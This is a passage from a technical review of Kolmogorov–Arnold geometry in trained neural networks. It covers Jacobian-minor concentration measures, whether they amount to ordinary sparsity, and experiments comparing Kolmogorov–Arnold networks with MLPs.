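The sine product differs more from the other targets under a stricter threshold. When the threshold is set so that only 0.01% of rows count as zero before training, 2.07% of the size-3 minors are zero after training on the sine product, compared with 0.03% for the linear target and 0.05% for the random one. Hardly any minors are zero at nearly every input, so which minors are zero changes with the input, as it does in the proof.

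The participation ratio separates the targets less clearly. Freedman and Mulligan describe the networks trained on random targets as similar to untrained ones, but the size-3 ratio of these random-target networks fell more than half as far as that of the networks that learned the sine product. The ratio for single entries fell further. Some of the concentration therefore appears even when a network learns almost nothing.

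All these networks are also far from the proof's pattern. With 32 sums and three inputs, the proof would make at least 29 rows zero at a typical point, leaving at most one of the 4,960 size-3 minors nonzero. One inactive unit would make 9.4% of these minors zero, and two would make 18.1% zero, so the measured 12.3% corresponds to between one and two inactive units. Freedman and Mulligan acknowledge the gap and say that a statistically significant increase is what matters for their study.

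Training also made the minors vary far more in magnitude. In networks trained on the sine product, the size-3 minors at the 99th percentile were about 10⁴⁵ times as large as those at the 1st percentile, compared with about 10⁴ times before training. Freedman and Mulligan compare the growth of the largest minors to the roughness of Kolmogorov's original inner functions, whose slopes are unbounded. They know that Fridman's version has bounded slopes, but think training is unlikely to find such a delicate construction.

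### When the pattern appears

In a 32-unit network learning the sine product, the number of zero rows began to rise when R² reached about 0.5. The participation and rotation ratios changed at about the same time or slightly earlier.

Freedman and Mulligan then varied the difficulty of the task by replacing sin(πx) with sin(λπx) for each input. The pattern was clear for λ between about 0.7 and 1.2. Below this range the function is smoother and the pattern fades, while above it the networks increasingly fail to learn. The pattern was also clear for a product of three bell curves when the curves were neither very narrow nor very wide. They call this middle range a "Goldilocks regime".

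The minors were most concentrated near λ = 1.2, where R² was only about 0.85, and Freedman and Mulligan do not know why. More concentration does not always mean better performance, even within the range where the pattern is clear.

More surprisingly, the result for the random target depended on the batch size, the number of examples used for each update of the weights. The results above are for batches of 250. With batches of 32 or 64, many rows were zero, but at least 95% of them were zero at almost every input. These rows belonged to dead units with tiny weights, unlike the zero rows in the proof, which change from input to input. When each update used all 1,000 examples, the zero rows did change with the input, and the pattern was nearly as strong as for the sine product, although the network still could not memorize the random numbers.

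Freedman and Mulligan suspected that the hidden layer had prepared the data well but a weighted sum was too simple to make use of it. They tested this by freezing the hidden layer and training a second MLP on its outputs. This combination memorized a noticeable part of the random target only if the first network had trained on all the examples at once, which was also the only case with a strong, changing pattern. Neither a wider one-layer network nor a second MLP on an untrained hidden layer did as well.

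Of these experiments, this result comes closest to the proof's separation between preparing the data and fitting the target. It does not show that the proof's geometry is the cause, because training with larger batches may change the hidden layer in other ways that help memorization. None of the networks could predict random values they had not seen, so the pattern can also develop when there is no rule to learn.

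### A measure between 0 and 1

The largest possible participation ratio depends on the number of minors, which makes raw values hard to compare between networks. A ratio of √2 could come from two equal minors out of two, with no concentration at all, or from two equal minors out of 16. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, put the ratio on a fixed scale:

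C₂ = 1 − 2·log(PR)/log N,

where PR is the participation ratio and N is the number of minors. The value is 0 when all minors have the same absolute value and 1 when only one is different from zero. It gives 0 for the two minors out of two and 0.75 for the two out of 16.

The formula belongs to a family based on Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided. If pᵢ is the i-th minor's share of the total absolute value, then

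C_α = 1 − H_α/log N, with H_α = log(Σpᵢ^α)/(1 − α).

At α = 1 and α = ∞, C_α is defined as a limit. A small α gives more weight to small minors, while α = ∞ gives weight only to the largest. C_α never decreases as α grows.

Fernández and colleagues trained networks with 8 and 32 GeLU units on the same sine product, using 4,096 training points and 500 passes through the data. Average R² on new points was 0.60 with 8 units and 0.93 with 32. They calculated every minor at 1,024 test points for each of four runs. These are the average concentrations before and after training:

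| Minor size | α | 8 units, before | 8 units, after | 32 units, before | 32 units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 2 | ∞ | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
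| 3 | 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 3 | ∞ | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

Training increased the concentration in every row, and the increase was greater for larger minors. For minors of size 3 in networks with 32 units, a C₂ of 0.12 is what we would see if about 1,760 minors shared the total equally, and a C₂ of 0.64 is what we would see if about 22 did. The values for α = ∞ imply that the largest minor's typical share of the total rose from 0.3% to about 12%. In the proof, it would be 100%.

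Even with the fixed scale, some comparisons between widths are unfair. For size-3 minors, untrained networks with 8 units already score about twice as high as those with 32, so seeing the effect of training still requires knowing a network's score before training.

Freedman and Mulligan's size-3 averages for 32 units convert to about 0.22 before training on the sine product and 0.34 after. The conversion is rough, because the formula should be applied at each input before averaging. Even so, the increase is much smaller than the one Fernández and colleagues found. The two experiments differ in their starting weights, amount of data and length of training. Fernández and colleagues used smaller starting weights, which put the slopes of most untrained units between about 0.36 and 0.64. With Freedman and Mulligan's weights, the range is about 0.09 to 0.91, so their minors were less even before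 training.

In the 32-unit networks, the concentration of size-3 minors began to rise before the networks had learned anything useful. C₂ reached 0.2 after 19 passes through the data, when predictions were still no better than a constant. It reached 0.5 after 52 passes, whereas R² took 82. The rise began earlier than Freedman and Mulligan reported. C₂ peaked at 0.66 after 238 passes and fell slightly to 0.64 by the end of training, while R² rose from about 0.85 to 0.93.

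Around the time of the peak, many units were dead, meaning that their input weights had almost vanished. There were no dead units at first, about 13 out of 32 on average after 227 passes, and about five at the end. Dead units produce zero rows at every input, which Freedman and Mulligan do not count as Kolmogorov–Arnold geometry. If 13 units were dead and all the remaining minors were equal, C₂ would be about 0.2, so dead units could account for some of the peak but not most of it.

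Fernández and colleagues also counted units with a slope below 0.05 at a given input, whatever their weights. The share of such units grew from 0.1% before training to 11.4% at the end, or between three and four of the 32 units. That is more than the roughly one or two in Freedman and Mulligan's networks, although the thresholds differ, and far fewer than the 29 in the proof.

### How much of the pattern is ordinary sparsity

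Sparsity normally means that most numbers in a set are zero or close to it. Freedman noted in 2024 that concentration is nearly the same as sparsity for minors of size 1. He proposed that larger minors would reveal how groups of units work together.

For a network with one hidden layer, a short calculation by Fernández and colleagues shows what the larger minors contain. The Jacobian's row for a unit is the unit's weights multiplied by the slope of its activation function at the current input. One can take these slopes out of the determinant, so that

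minor = (product of the k slopes) × (determinant of the k units' weights).

Suppose two units have weights (1, 2) and (3, 1). The determinant of the weights is 1·1 − 2·3 = −5. The minor is −5 at an input where both slopes are 1, and −0.5 where one slope is 1 and the other is 0.1. The determinant is the same at every input, so only the slopes can change the minor.

With ReLU the result is even simpler, because every slope is 0 or 1. Each minor is then either zero or a fixed number, and the list of active units determines the whole pattern. The changing zero rows in these networks are therefore a form of activation sparsity, which is common and can be explained without a theorem.

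The formula also explains why the effect tends to grow with the size of the minors. Suppose 16 units have slope 1, the other 16 have slope 0.3, and all the determinants are equal. The participation ratio is 88% of its maximum for single entries but 69% for size-3 minors, because the small slopes multiply. So a stronger signal in larger minors does not by itself show that units act in groups.

Freedman and Mulligan offer two replies to the objection that they are measuring sparsity. First, they separately count "dependent" minors, which are close to zero even though none of the smaller minors inside them are. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has determinant zero, but none of its entries are zero. Second, they point to alignment, the tendency of large minors to belong to particular groups of units, which they measure with the rotation ratio.

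Dependent minors are a small part of the pattern. After training on the sine product, 2.4% of pairs of units were dependent, compared with 1.0% for the linear target and 1.5% for the random one. For triples, the figures were 1.1%, 1.1% and 1.6%, so the sine product stood out only at the strictest threshold, where 0.14% of its triples were dependent, compared with 0.01% and 0.02%. By the formula, a dependent minor must come from a small weight determinant, several fairly small slopes, or both. A small determinant may mean that units respond to nearly the same direction in the inputs, which measuring ordinary sparsity would not detect, but the determinant is a fixed property of the weights.

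The target itself could encourage such shared directions. With a = πx₁, b = πx₂ and c = πx₃,

sin a · sin b · sin c = ¼[sin(a + b − c) + sin(a − b + c) + sin(−a + b + c) − sin(a + b + c)].

A network therefore needs waves in only four directions. This is also an exact representation in the theorem's form, with four sums and straight-line inner functions, so the target does not require the proof's staircases. If 32 units were divided equally among these directions, units with the same direction would have parallel weights, so 23% of pairs would be dependent and 59% of the size-3 minors would be zero at every input. Freedman and Mulligan's networks were not close to this arrangement, but a weaker tendency toward it would still concentrate the minors for a reason specific to this target.

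The rotation ratio does not distinguish alignment from sparsity either. In the example with three hidden units, Jacobian A has a high ratio because one row is zero and each of the other two depends on a single input. Mixing the units generally spreads a few large rows across all the units, which shrinks the largest minor.

Comparing minors of different sizes gives some indirect evidence of alignment. In Freedman and Mulligan's networks, the participation ratio fell by 3% for single entries and by 40% for size-3 minors. Multiplying three uneven slopes should by itself lower the ratio for size-3 minors by only about 10%, so the weight determinants probably became less even too. In the 32-unit networks of Fernández and colleagues, the ratio fell by 45% for single entries. The same estimate gives a drop of 83% for size-3 minors, close to the actual 88%, so multiplied slopes could explain most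 of the concentration in these networks. The estimate is crude because changes in the weights can hide changes in the slopes.

A more direct test would keep the slopes of a trained network and replace its weights with random ones. Any concentration that disappeared would have come from how the weights fit the slopes or each other. Neither paper reports this comparison.

Freedman and Mulligan also tested whether the pattern depends on the target's axes. They rotated the inputs to the sine product in ten random ways, so that each sine depended on a mixture of inputs. The number of zero rows and the participation ratios hardly changed. The rotation ratio fell to about a tenth of its earlier value but stayed above 1. They consider this unsurprising if training finds something like the proof's inner map, which does not depend on the target.

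For size-3 minors, however, the formula gives a simpler explanation. A network that solves the original task also solves the rotated one if its input weights are rotated to match. With three inputs, rotating the weights leaves the absolute value of every size-3 weight determinant unchanged, so these minors cannot be used to detect the rotation. The results may still differ between the two tasks because the cube of possible inputs does not rotate with the target.

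### Handwritten digits and deeper networks

In late 2025, a follow-up study looked for the pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels as inputs. The networks had two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 GeLU units and reached about 98% accuracy. Their minors became more concentrated during training, whether the researchers chose pixels from a small neighbourhood, from the whole image or only from places far apart. Training on shifted or otherwise altered images also concentrated the minors, but somewhat less.

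These networks have fewer hidden units than inputs, so they cannot satisfy the proof's majority condition, which requires 1,569 sums for 784 inputs. Concentrated minors in a layer of 256 units may still be interesting, but they cannot serve the same purpose as in the proof.

At least part of the similarity between the results for near and distant pixels is also unavoidable. In the first hidden layer, the choice of pixels affects only the weight determinant, so a unit with a slope close to zero makes all its minors small, whichever pixels one chooses.

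The measurements also cover only a tiny sample. A layer of 256 units has more than 200 trillion size-3 minors, and the study used at most 10,000 sets of units and 10,000 sets of pixels, or 100 million minors, at a time. The study inverts the participation ratio, as Freedman's original formula did, so higher values mean more concentration. Its printed definition of the rotation ratio seems to be reversed, and it reports that the largest neighbourhoods contain more pixels than an image has.

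Deeper layers could provide a better test of whether minors reveal more than sparsity. The Jacobian of the second hidden layer with respect to the original inputs is

J = D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where W₁ and W₂ contain the weights of the two layers and D₁ and D₂ contain their slopes. One can still take the slopes in D₂ out of each minor, but what remains is a determinant of W₂D₁W₁, which changes with the input because D₁ does. Two units in the second layer can therefore respond to the same direction at one input and to different directions at another, even if both remain fully active. In a network with one hidden layer this is impossible.

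*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures the Jacobians of transformer blocks, which describe how each block's output responds to small changes in its input, in Llama 3.1 8B and two other language models. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians come in complex pairs, which the paper interprets as rotations. Applying the same rotation to a Jacobian's inputs and outputs changes its minors but not its eigenvalues, so this result is not evidence for or against Kolmogorov–Arnold geometry.

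Mathew Vanherreweghe, of the company Logical Intelligence, addressed the question more directly in a September 2026 talk, *Sparsity Before Averaging: Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Language Models*. His abstract in the conference programme, Harvard CMSA's *GML 2026* (2026), describes searching for the same pattern in large language models using their Jacobians.

### Whether the pattern helps networks learn

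Freedman and Mulligan found that the pattern tends to accompany learning on moderately difficult tasks, and Fernández and colleagues found that it begins slightly before the learning. It could help a network learn, or it could be a side effect of the weights growing. As the weights grow, units move away from the middle of the activation function, where their slopes are similar, so the minors become less even.

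The only reported intervention comes from Freedman and Mulligan, who write that penalizing the pattern in the training objective "can prevent learning". They take this as a hint that the fine pattern is often essential to finding useful large-scale changes, but they do not give the penalty's formula, the tasks or any results.

Even a well-documented failure of this kind would be hard to interpret. For the minors of a network with one hidden layer to be equally large at every input, the slopes of its units would have to keep the same proportions everywhere. GeLU units with different directions can come close to this only by staying in a narrow range where the activation function is nearly straight, which makes the network nearly linear. A strong enough penalty would therefore stop the network from learning the sine product just by keeping it close to linear. The same reasoning may explain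 why networks trained on the linear target showed no pattern, since fitting that target requires no curvature.

Encouraging the pattern would be more informative, especially if networks then learned faster than with a similar penalty that encourages ordinary sparsity. Freedman proposed alternating normal training steps with steps that increase or decrease the concentration of minors. He expected the effect to depend on timing, because concentrating too early might lock in a concept before the network has trained on enough data. Freedman and Mulligan report that early experiments of this kind suggest that improving learning this way will take considerable care.

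The amount of computation is a further obstacle, because the number of minors grows very quickly with the size of the network. As an alternative that takes little computation, Freedman and Mulligan suggest adding a small wave to the activation function, as in x + 0.1·sin(10x). The slope of this function, 1 + cos(10x), varies between 0 and 2 and returns to 0 about every 0.63 units. Each hidden unit would then be flat at many separate places, somewhat like the proof's staircases. Other researchers have tried oscillating activation functions with mixed results, and Freedman and Mulligan think they may work better at particular layers and stages of training.

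## Networks built to follow the theorem

In an ordinary MLP, any resemblance to the theorem has to develop during training, but an engineer can also build sums of one-variable functions into a network and test how well it learns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *KAN* with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), whose one-variable functions are trainable. Most earlier networks of this kind kept to the theorem's two stages, while Liu and colleagues allowed any number of layers.

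### Functions on the edges

A KAN replaces each weight of an MLP with a trainable function on the connection between two units, called an edge, and the units only add. If a layer receives x₁, …, xₙ, its j-th output is

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ).

Each layer's outputs are the inputs of the next layer. A KAN's shape is the list of its layer widths. For example, a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden units and one output. Its ten inner and five outer functions match the theorem's formula for two inputs.

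Each edge function is mainly a spline, a curve of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A cubic spline on G intervals has G + 3 adjustable coefficients, each of which affects only a short stretch of the curve. When training stalls, researchers can replace each spline with one that follows the same curve but has more intervals, then continue training.

Multiplication needs only a [2, 2, 1] KAN:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

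The four inner functions are straight lines, so the hidden units compute u = x + y and v = x − y. The two outer functions are ¼u² and −¼v². For the inputs 3 and 4, the hidden values are 7 and −1, and the output is 12.25 − 0.25 = 12. Liu and colleagues built this version by hand. They also trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN to multiply and removed the units that contributed little. Two hidden units remained, but they computed x + y and x² + y², the two sums in the earlier formula xy = ½((x + y)² − (x² + y²)).

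### Where KANs depart from the theorem

*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* lists the main differences:

| | Theorem | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inner functions | The same for every target | Trained for each target |
| Smoothness of inner functions | Lipschitz at best | Smooth splines |
| Layers of functions | Two | Any number |
| Sums for n inputs | 2n + 1 | Any number |
| Separation of cells | Different cells get different addresses | Nothing enforces this |
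| Outer stage | Can use a single one-variable function | Spread over several layers |

The first two differences are connected. No single set of smooth inner functions can work for every target, so a KAN with smooth functions has to adapt them to each target. According to the *Guide*, Lai and Shen (2025) instead keep the theorem's universal inner functions and fit only the outer function with splines.

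### What the guarantees assume

Liu and colleagues prove an error bound for KANs. Suppose the target is exactly a composition of KAN layers whose functions all have k + 1 continuous derivatives. Then a KAN of the same shape, with splines of degree k on G intervals, can approximate it with an error of at most C/Gᵏ⁺¹. With cubic splines, doubling the number of intervals divides this bound by 16, regardless of the number of inputs. But C depends on the target and its decomposition, and Liu and colleagues leave open how fast it grows with the number of inputs.

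This bound needs a decomposition into smooth functions, and the functions in the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem are not smooth. Any formula that combines addition, multiplication and smooth one-variable functions meets the condition, because products can be rewritten using squares. Division is also allowed if the denominator stays away from zero. The function |x − y| does not qualify, because it is not smooth and any composition of smooth functions is.

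Vitushkin's measure divides a function's smoothness by its number of variables. Cubic splines require one-variable functions with four continuous derivatives, which have a ratio of 4. Functions of two variables with seven continuous derivatives have a ratio of only 3.5, so some of them also have no suitable decomposition at any depth, even though they are smooth.

Wang (2026), in *Singularity Formation*, a doctoral thesis by one of the KAN paper's authors, calls the assumption strong and does not expect the error to fall this quickly in all machine-learning problems. The thesis also shows why depth matters, using the target

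exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))).

A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN, which can compute the squares, the sines and the exponential in successive layers, learned smooth functions. A [4, 9, 1] KAN, which has exactly the theorem's shape for four inputs, learned rapidly oscillating functions on some edges. It was less accurate and began to overfit as the splines became finer. The theorem guarantees that some set of 45 continuous functions would let a network of this shape represent the target function exactly, but training with splines did not come close to finding such a set.

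Universal approximation requires much less. Ismailov considers KANs in which every edge function is either a straight line or one fixed continuous function σ. With no limit on depth, these networks can approximate every continuous function if and only if σ is not a straight line. With two hidden layers, they can do so if and only if σ is not a polynomial.

A KAN that can square numbers can also multiply them, so with enough layers it can compute every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. The network can also build the square from other nonlinear polynomials. For instance, if σ(t) = t³, then σ(t + 1) − σ(t) = 3t² + 3t + 1, and subtracting the straight-line function 3t + 1 and dividing by 3 leaves t². Depth matters because with only two hidden layers, the degree of the result has a fixed limit, however many units the network has.

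Ismailov also proves that KANs with the splines of Liu and colleagues are universal even if the splines' degree and intervals are fixed in advance, so a larger network can make up for coarse splines. These results do not bound how large the network must be. For two hidden layers, the proof builds an ordinary MLP inside the KAN, so the guarantee comes from the universal approximation theorem rather than Kolmogorov's theorem.

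### A different version of the theorem

Guilhoto and Perdikaris (2025), in *Deep Learning Alternatives of the Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem*, consider Kolmogorov's original formula the least practical version for designing networks, partly because it has so many inner functions. They prefer one that Miklós Laczkovich published in 2021:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ g(λᵢ₁φᵢ(x₁) + … + λᵢₙφᵢ(xₙ)).

It needs more than (2 + √2)(2n − 1) terms and covers bounded continuous functions on the whole space, not just the cube. With ten inputs, it uses 65 inner functions and 650 weights instead of Kolmogorov's 210 inner functions.

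Their network, ActNet, stacks layers that compute these inner sums. Each unit has one trainable function, a mixture of sine waves, which it applies to every input before weighting the results. ActNet departs from the theorem in much the same way as a KAN, by learning its inner functions and using many layers. An earlier version kept the theorem's requirements that the weights be positive and the inner functions increasing, but this had no apparent practical benefit.

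Guilhoto and Perdikaris tested ActNet on differential equations. They trained the networks without examples of the solution, by reducing the amount by which the output violated the equation. They used networks with 10,000 to 100,000 parameters, tried 12 settings for each design at each size, and ran each setting three times. The table gives the lowest errors as a fraction of the solution's size. Siren is an MLP with sine activation functions.

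| Equation | ActNet | KAN | Siren | Plain MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, frequency 16 | 0.00063 | 0.18 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| Poisson, frequency 32 | 0.063 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| Helmholtz, frequency 16 | 0.0013 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.046 |
| Helmholtz, frequency 32 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.000056 | 0.00053 | 0.000021 | 0.00011 |

A network that output zero everywhere would have an error of 1, so KANs and plain MLPs learned nothing useful at frequency 32. ActNet and plain MLPs both beat KANs on every equation. ActNet also did well against networks designed for such problems. On an advection equation, its error was 0.000095, compared with 0.00055 for the best of those networks.

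It is unclear how much of this success comes from Laczkovich's formula, because the Poisson and Helmholtz solutions in these tests are products of sine waves and ActNet is built from sine waves, whereas the KANs used splines. A comparison with KANs that use the same waves would help separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the sine waves.

### KANs and MLPs at equal size or cost

An edge in a KAN costs much more than one in an MLP. By the formulas of Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, an edge with a cubic spline on five intervals has 11 trainable numbers and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with one number and two operations in an MLP. A fair comparison therefore has to match the networks' parameters or their operations. Yu and colleagues did both, and their averages by type of task were:

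| Task | Measure | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | Accuracy | 85.96% | 86.16% |
| Images | Accuracy | 77.88% | 85.88% |
| Text | Accuracy | 79.95% | 80.45% |
| Audio | Accuracy | 15.49% | 17.74% |
| Mathematical formulas | Error | 0.0012 | 0.0074 |

KANs were clearly better only on formulas. They did better on seven of eight formulas when the networks had equal numbers of parameters, but on only two when the networks used equal numbers of operations. In the second comparison, they did worse on one formula and about the same on the other five.

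When Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs trainable spline activation functions, the MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. Splines also brought MLPs level with KANs on the two tabular datasets they examined, and it made little difference whether each edge or only each unit had its own spline. The benefit therefore seems to come from trainable curves, which an MLP can have too.

*PowerMLP* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP-like network with a simpler way of computing splines. It was generally more accurate than KANs and trained about 40 times faster. *From Kolmogorov to Cauchy* (Li, 2025) reports that a shallow network with a different activation function had over 600 times less error than KANs on discontinuous functions, using similar or less computation.

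Some comparisons favour KAN-like networks. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that its networks match the accuracy of MLPs with up to six times fewer operations when both imitate large MLPs with random weights. But the trainable functions in these networks take several variables, so this result is not evidence for the theorem's one-variable form. In *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a KAN predicted daily minimum temperatures with a mean squared error of 1.42, against 7.06 for an MLP with about the same number of operations. The paper's other tasks are tiny, such as squaring numbers, so this result is weak evidence against the broader tests.

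KANs may have an advantage on rough or rapidly oscillating functions. Wang trained KANs and MLPs on a sum of ten waves. Large enough KANs learned all the frequencies at nearly the same time within 8,000 steps, while MLPs still fit the highest ones poorly after 80,000. On random functions, MLPs did better when the function was smooth and KANs did better when it was rough. The networks in this second test differed greatly in size, so it doesn't show which kind does better with equal resources.

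Most of the comparisons on differential equations in the *Guide* favour KANs over plain MLPs, although KANs usually train more slowly. The *Guide* also reports that studies designed to be fair often disagree, partly because the best type of edge function depends on the equation.

### Reading a formula from the edges

Each edge function has a single input, so it can be plotted as a curve. Liu and colleagues propose turning these curves into a formula. They train a KAN with a penalty that favours few active edges, remove unimportant units, and compare the remaining curves with known functions such as sines and logarithms. Then they fix the chosen functions and adjust only their scales and shifts. For the target exp(sin(πx) + y²), this method reduced a [2, 5, 1] KAN to a [2, 1, 1] KAN and recovered the exact formula.

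This works well with a single hidden unit because the target then almost determines the curves. If f(x, y) = g(a(x) + b(y)), the chain rule gives

(∂f/∂x)/(∂f/∂y) = a′(x)/b′(y),

wherever the derivatives are not zero. The left side depends only on f, so any other choice of a and b can differ only by shifts and a common scale. For x/y with positive inputs, the ratio is −y/x, so a and b must be log x and −log y, up to those changes. A KAN trained on division did learn logarithms and an exponential.

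With two hidden units, the curves are no longer determined. For any nonzero number c,

xy = ((x + cy)² − (x − cy)²)/(4c),

so there are infinitely many [2, 2, 1] KANs for multiplication, in addition to the one that training found. A plot of a square shows how one particular KAN multiplies, but another run could learn a different method.

Pruning does not always find the simplest form either. In relativity, velocities u and v, as fractions of the speed of light, combine to

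(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v).

In special relativity, velocities u and v, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv), so 0.5 and 0.5 combine to 0.8. Liu and colleagues built a KAN for this formula by hand with five layers of functions, whereas pruning produced one with only two. Two layers are enough because the rapidities, artanh u and artanh v, add to give the rapidity of the combined velocity. Liu and colleagues suggest that KANs could have led physicists to this quantity. (The paper prints arctan by mistake.) But the identity needs only one hidden unit, and the smallest accurate KAN they found had two, so its curves need not be rapidities.

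Matching a curve to a known function is also uncertain over a short range. Between −1 and 1, for example, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.01. In deeper KANs, the inputs to the later curves are themselves sums of learned functions and may have no familiar meaning. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, note that a deep KAN can be as opaque as an MLP when written out as a formula. In their alternative, each unit applies one function, selected from a list that includes x², sin x and eˣ, to a weighted sum. This is closer to an MLP with a different activation function for each unit, and its formulas are readable because the list is short.

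A KAN can show which inputs matter even when it does not reveal a formula. Wang describes a KAN with about 200 parameters that predicted one property of mathematical knots, the signature, from 17 others. It reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for an earlier MLP with about 300,000 parameters, and its plots highlighted the same three inputs researchers had identified with the MLP. Training 200 more KANs to look for other relations among the properties revealed known ones but no new ones.

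### What KANs imply about ordinary networks

When a small KAN is accurate, its target has a compact decomposition into smooth functions, at least approximately. An MLP that learns the same target may compute it differently, because its design doesn't require the same intermediate sums. The KAN can still suggest what to test in the MLP. If a KAN that learned to divide x by y uses logarithms, one could check whether the MLP's hidden units also encode log x and log y, and whether changing those values changes the output as the formula predicts.

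A KAN's failure does not cast doubt on the theorem, which concerns exact functions that splines cannot reproduce. It also does not show that ordinary networks lack an inner map and an outer function, because an MLP could have both without a separate curve for each input.

Two of these experiments moved a network closer to the theorem. One gave a KAN the exact shape the theorem prescribes for four inputs, which made learning worse. The other imposed Laczkovich's conditions on ActNet, which brought no apparent gain. Trainable activation functions, however, helped even in ordinary MLPs. KANs' successes on formulas are therefore better evidence that flexible activation functions help than that the theorem explains how networks learn.
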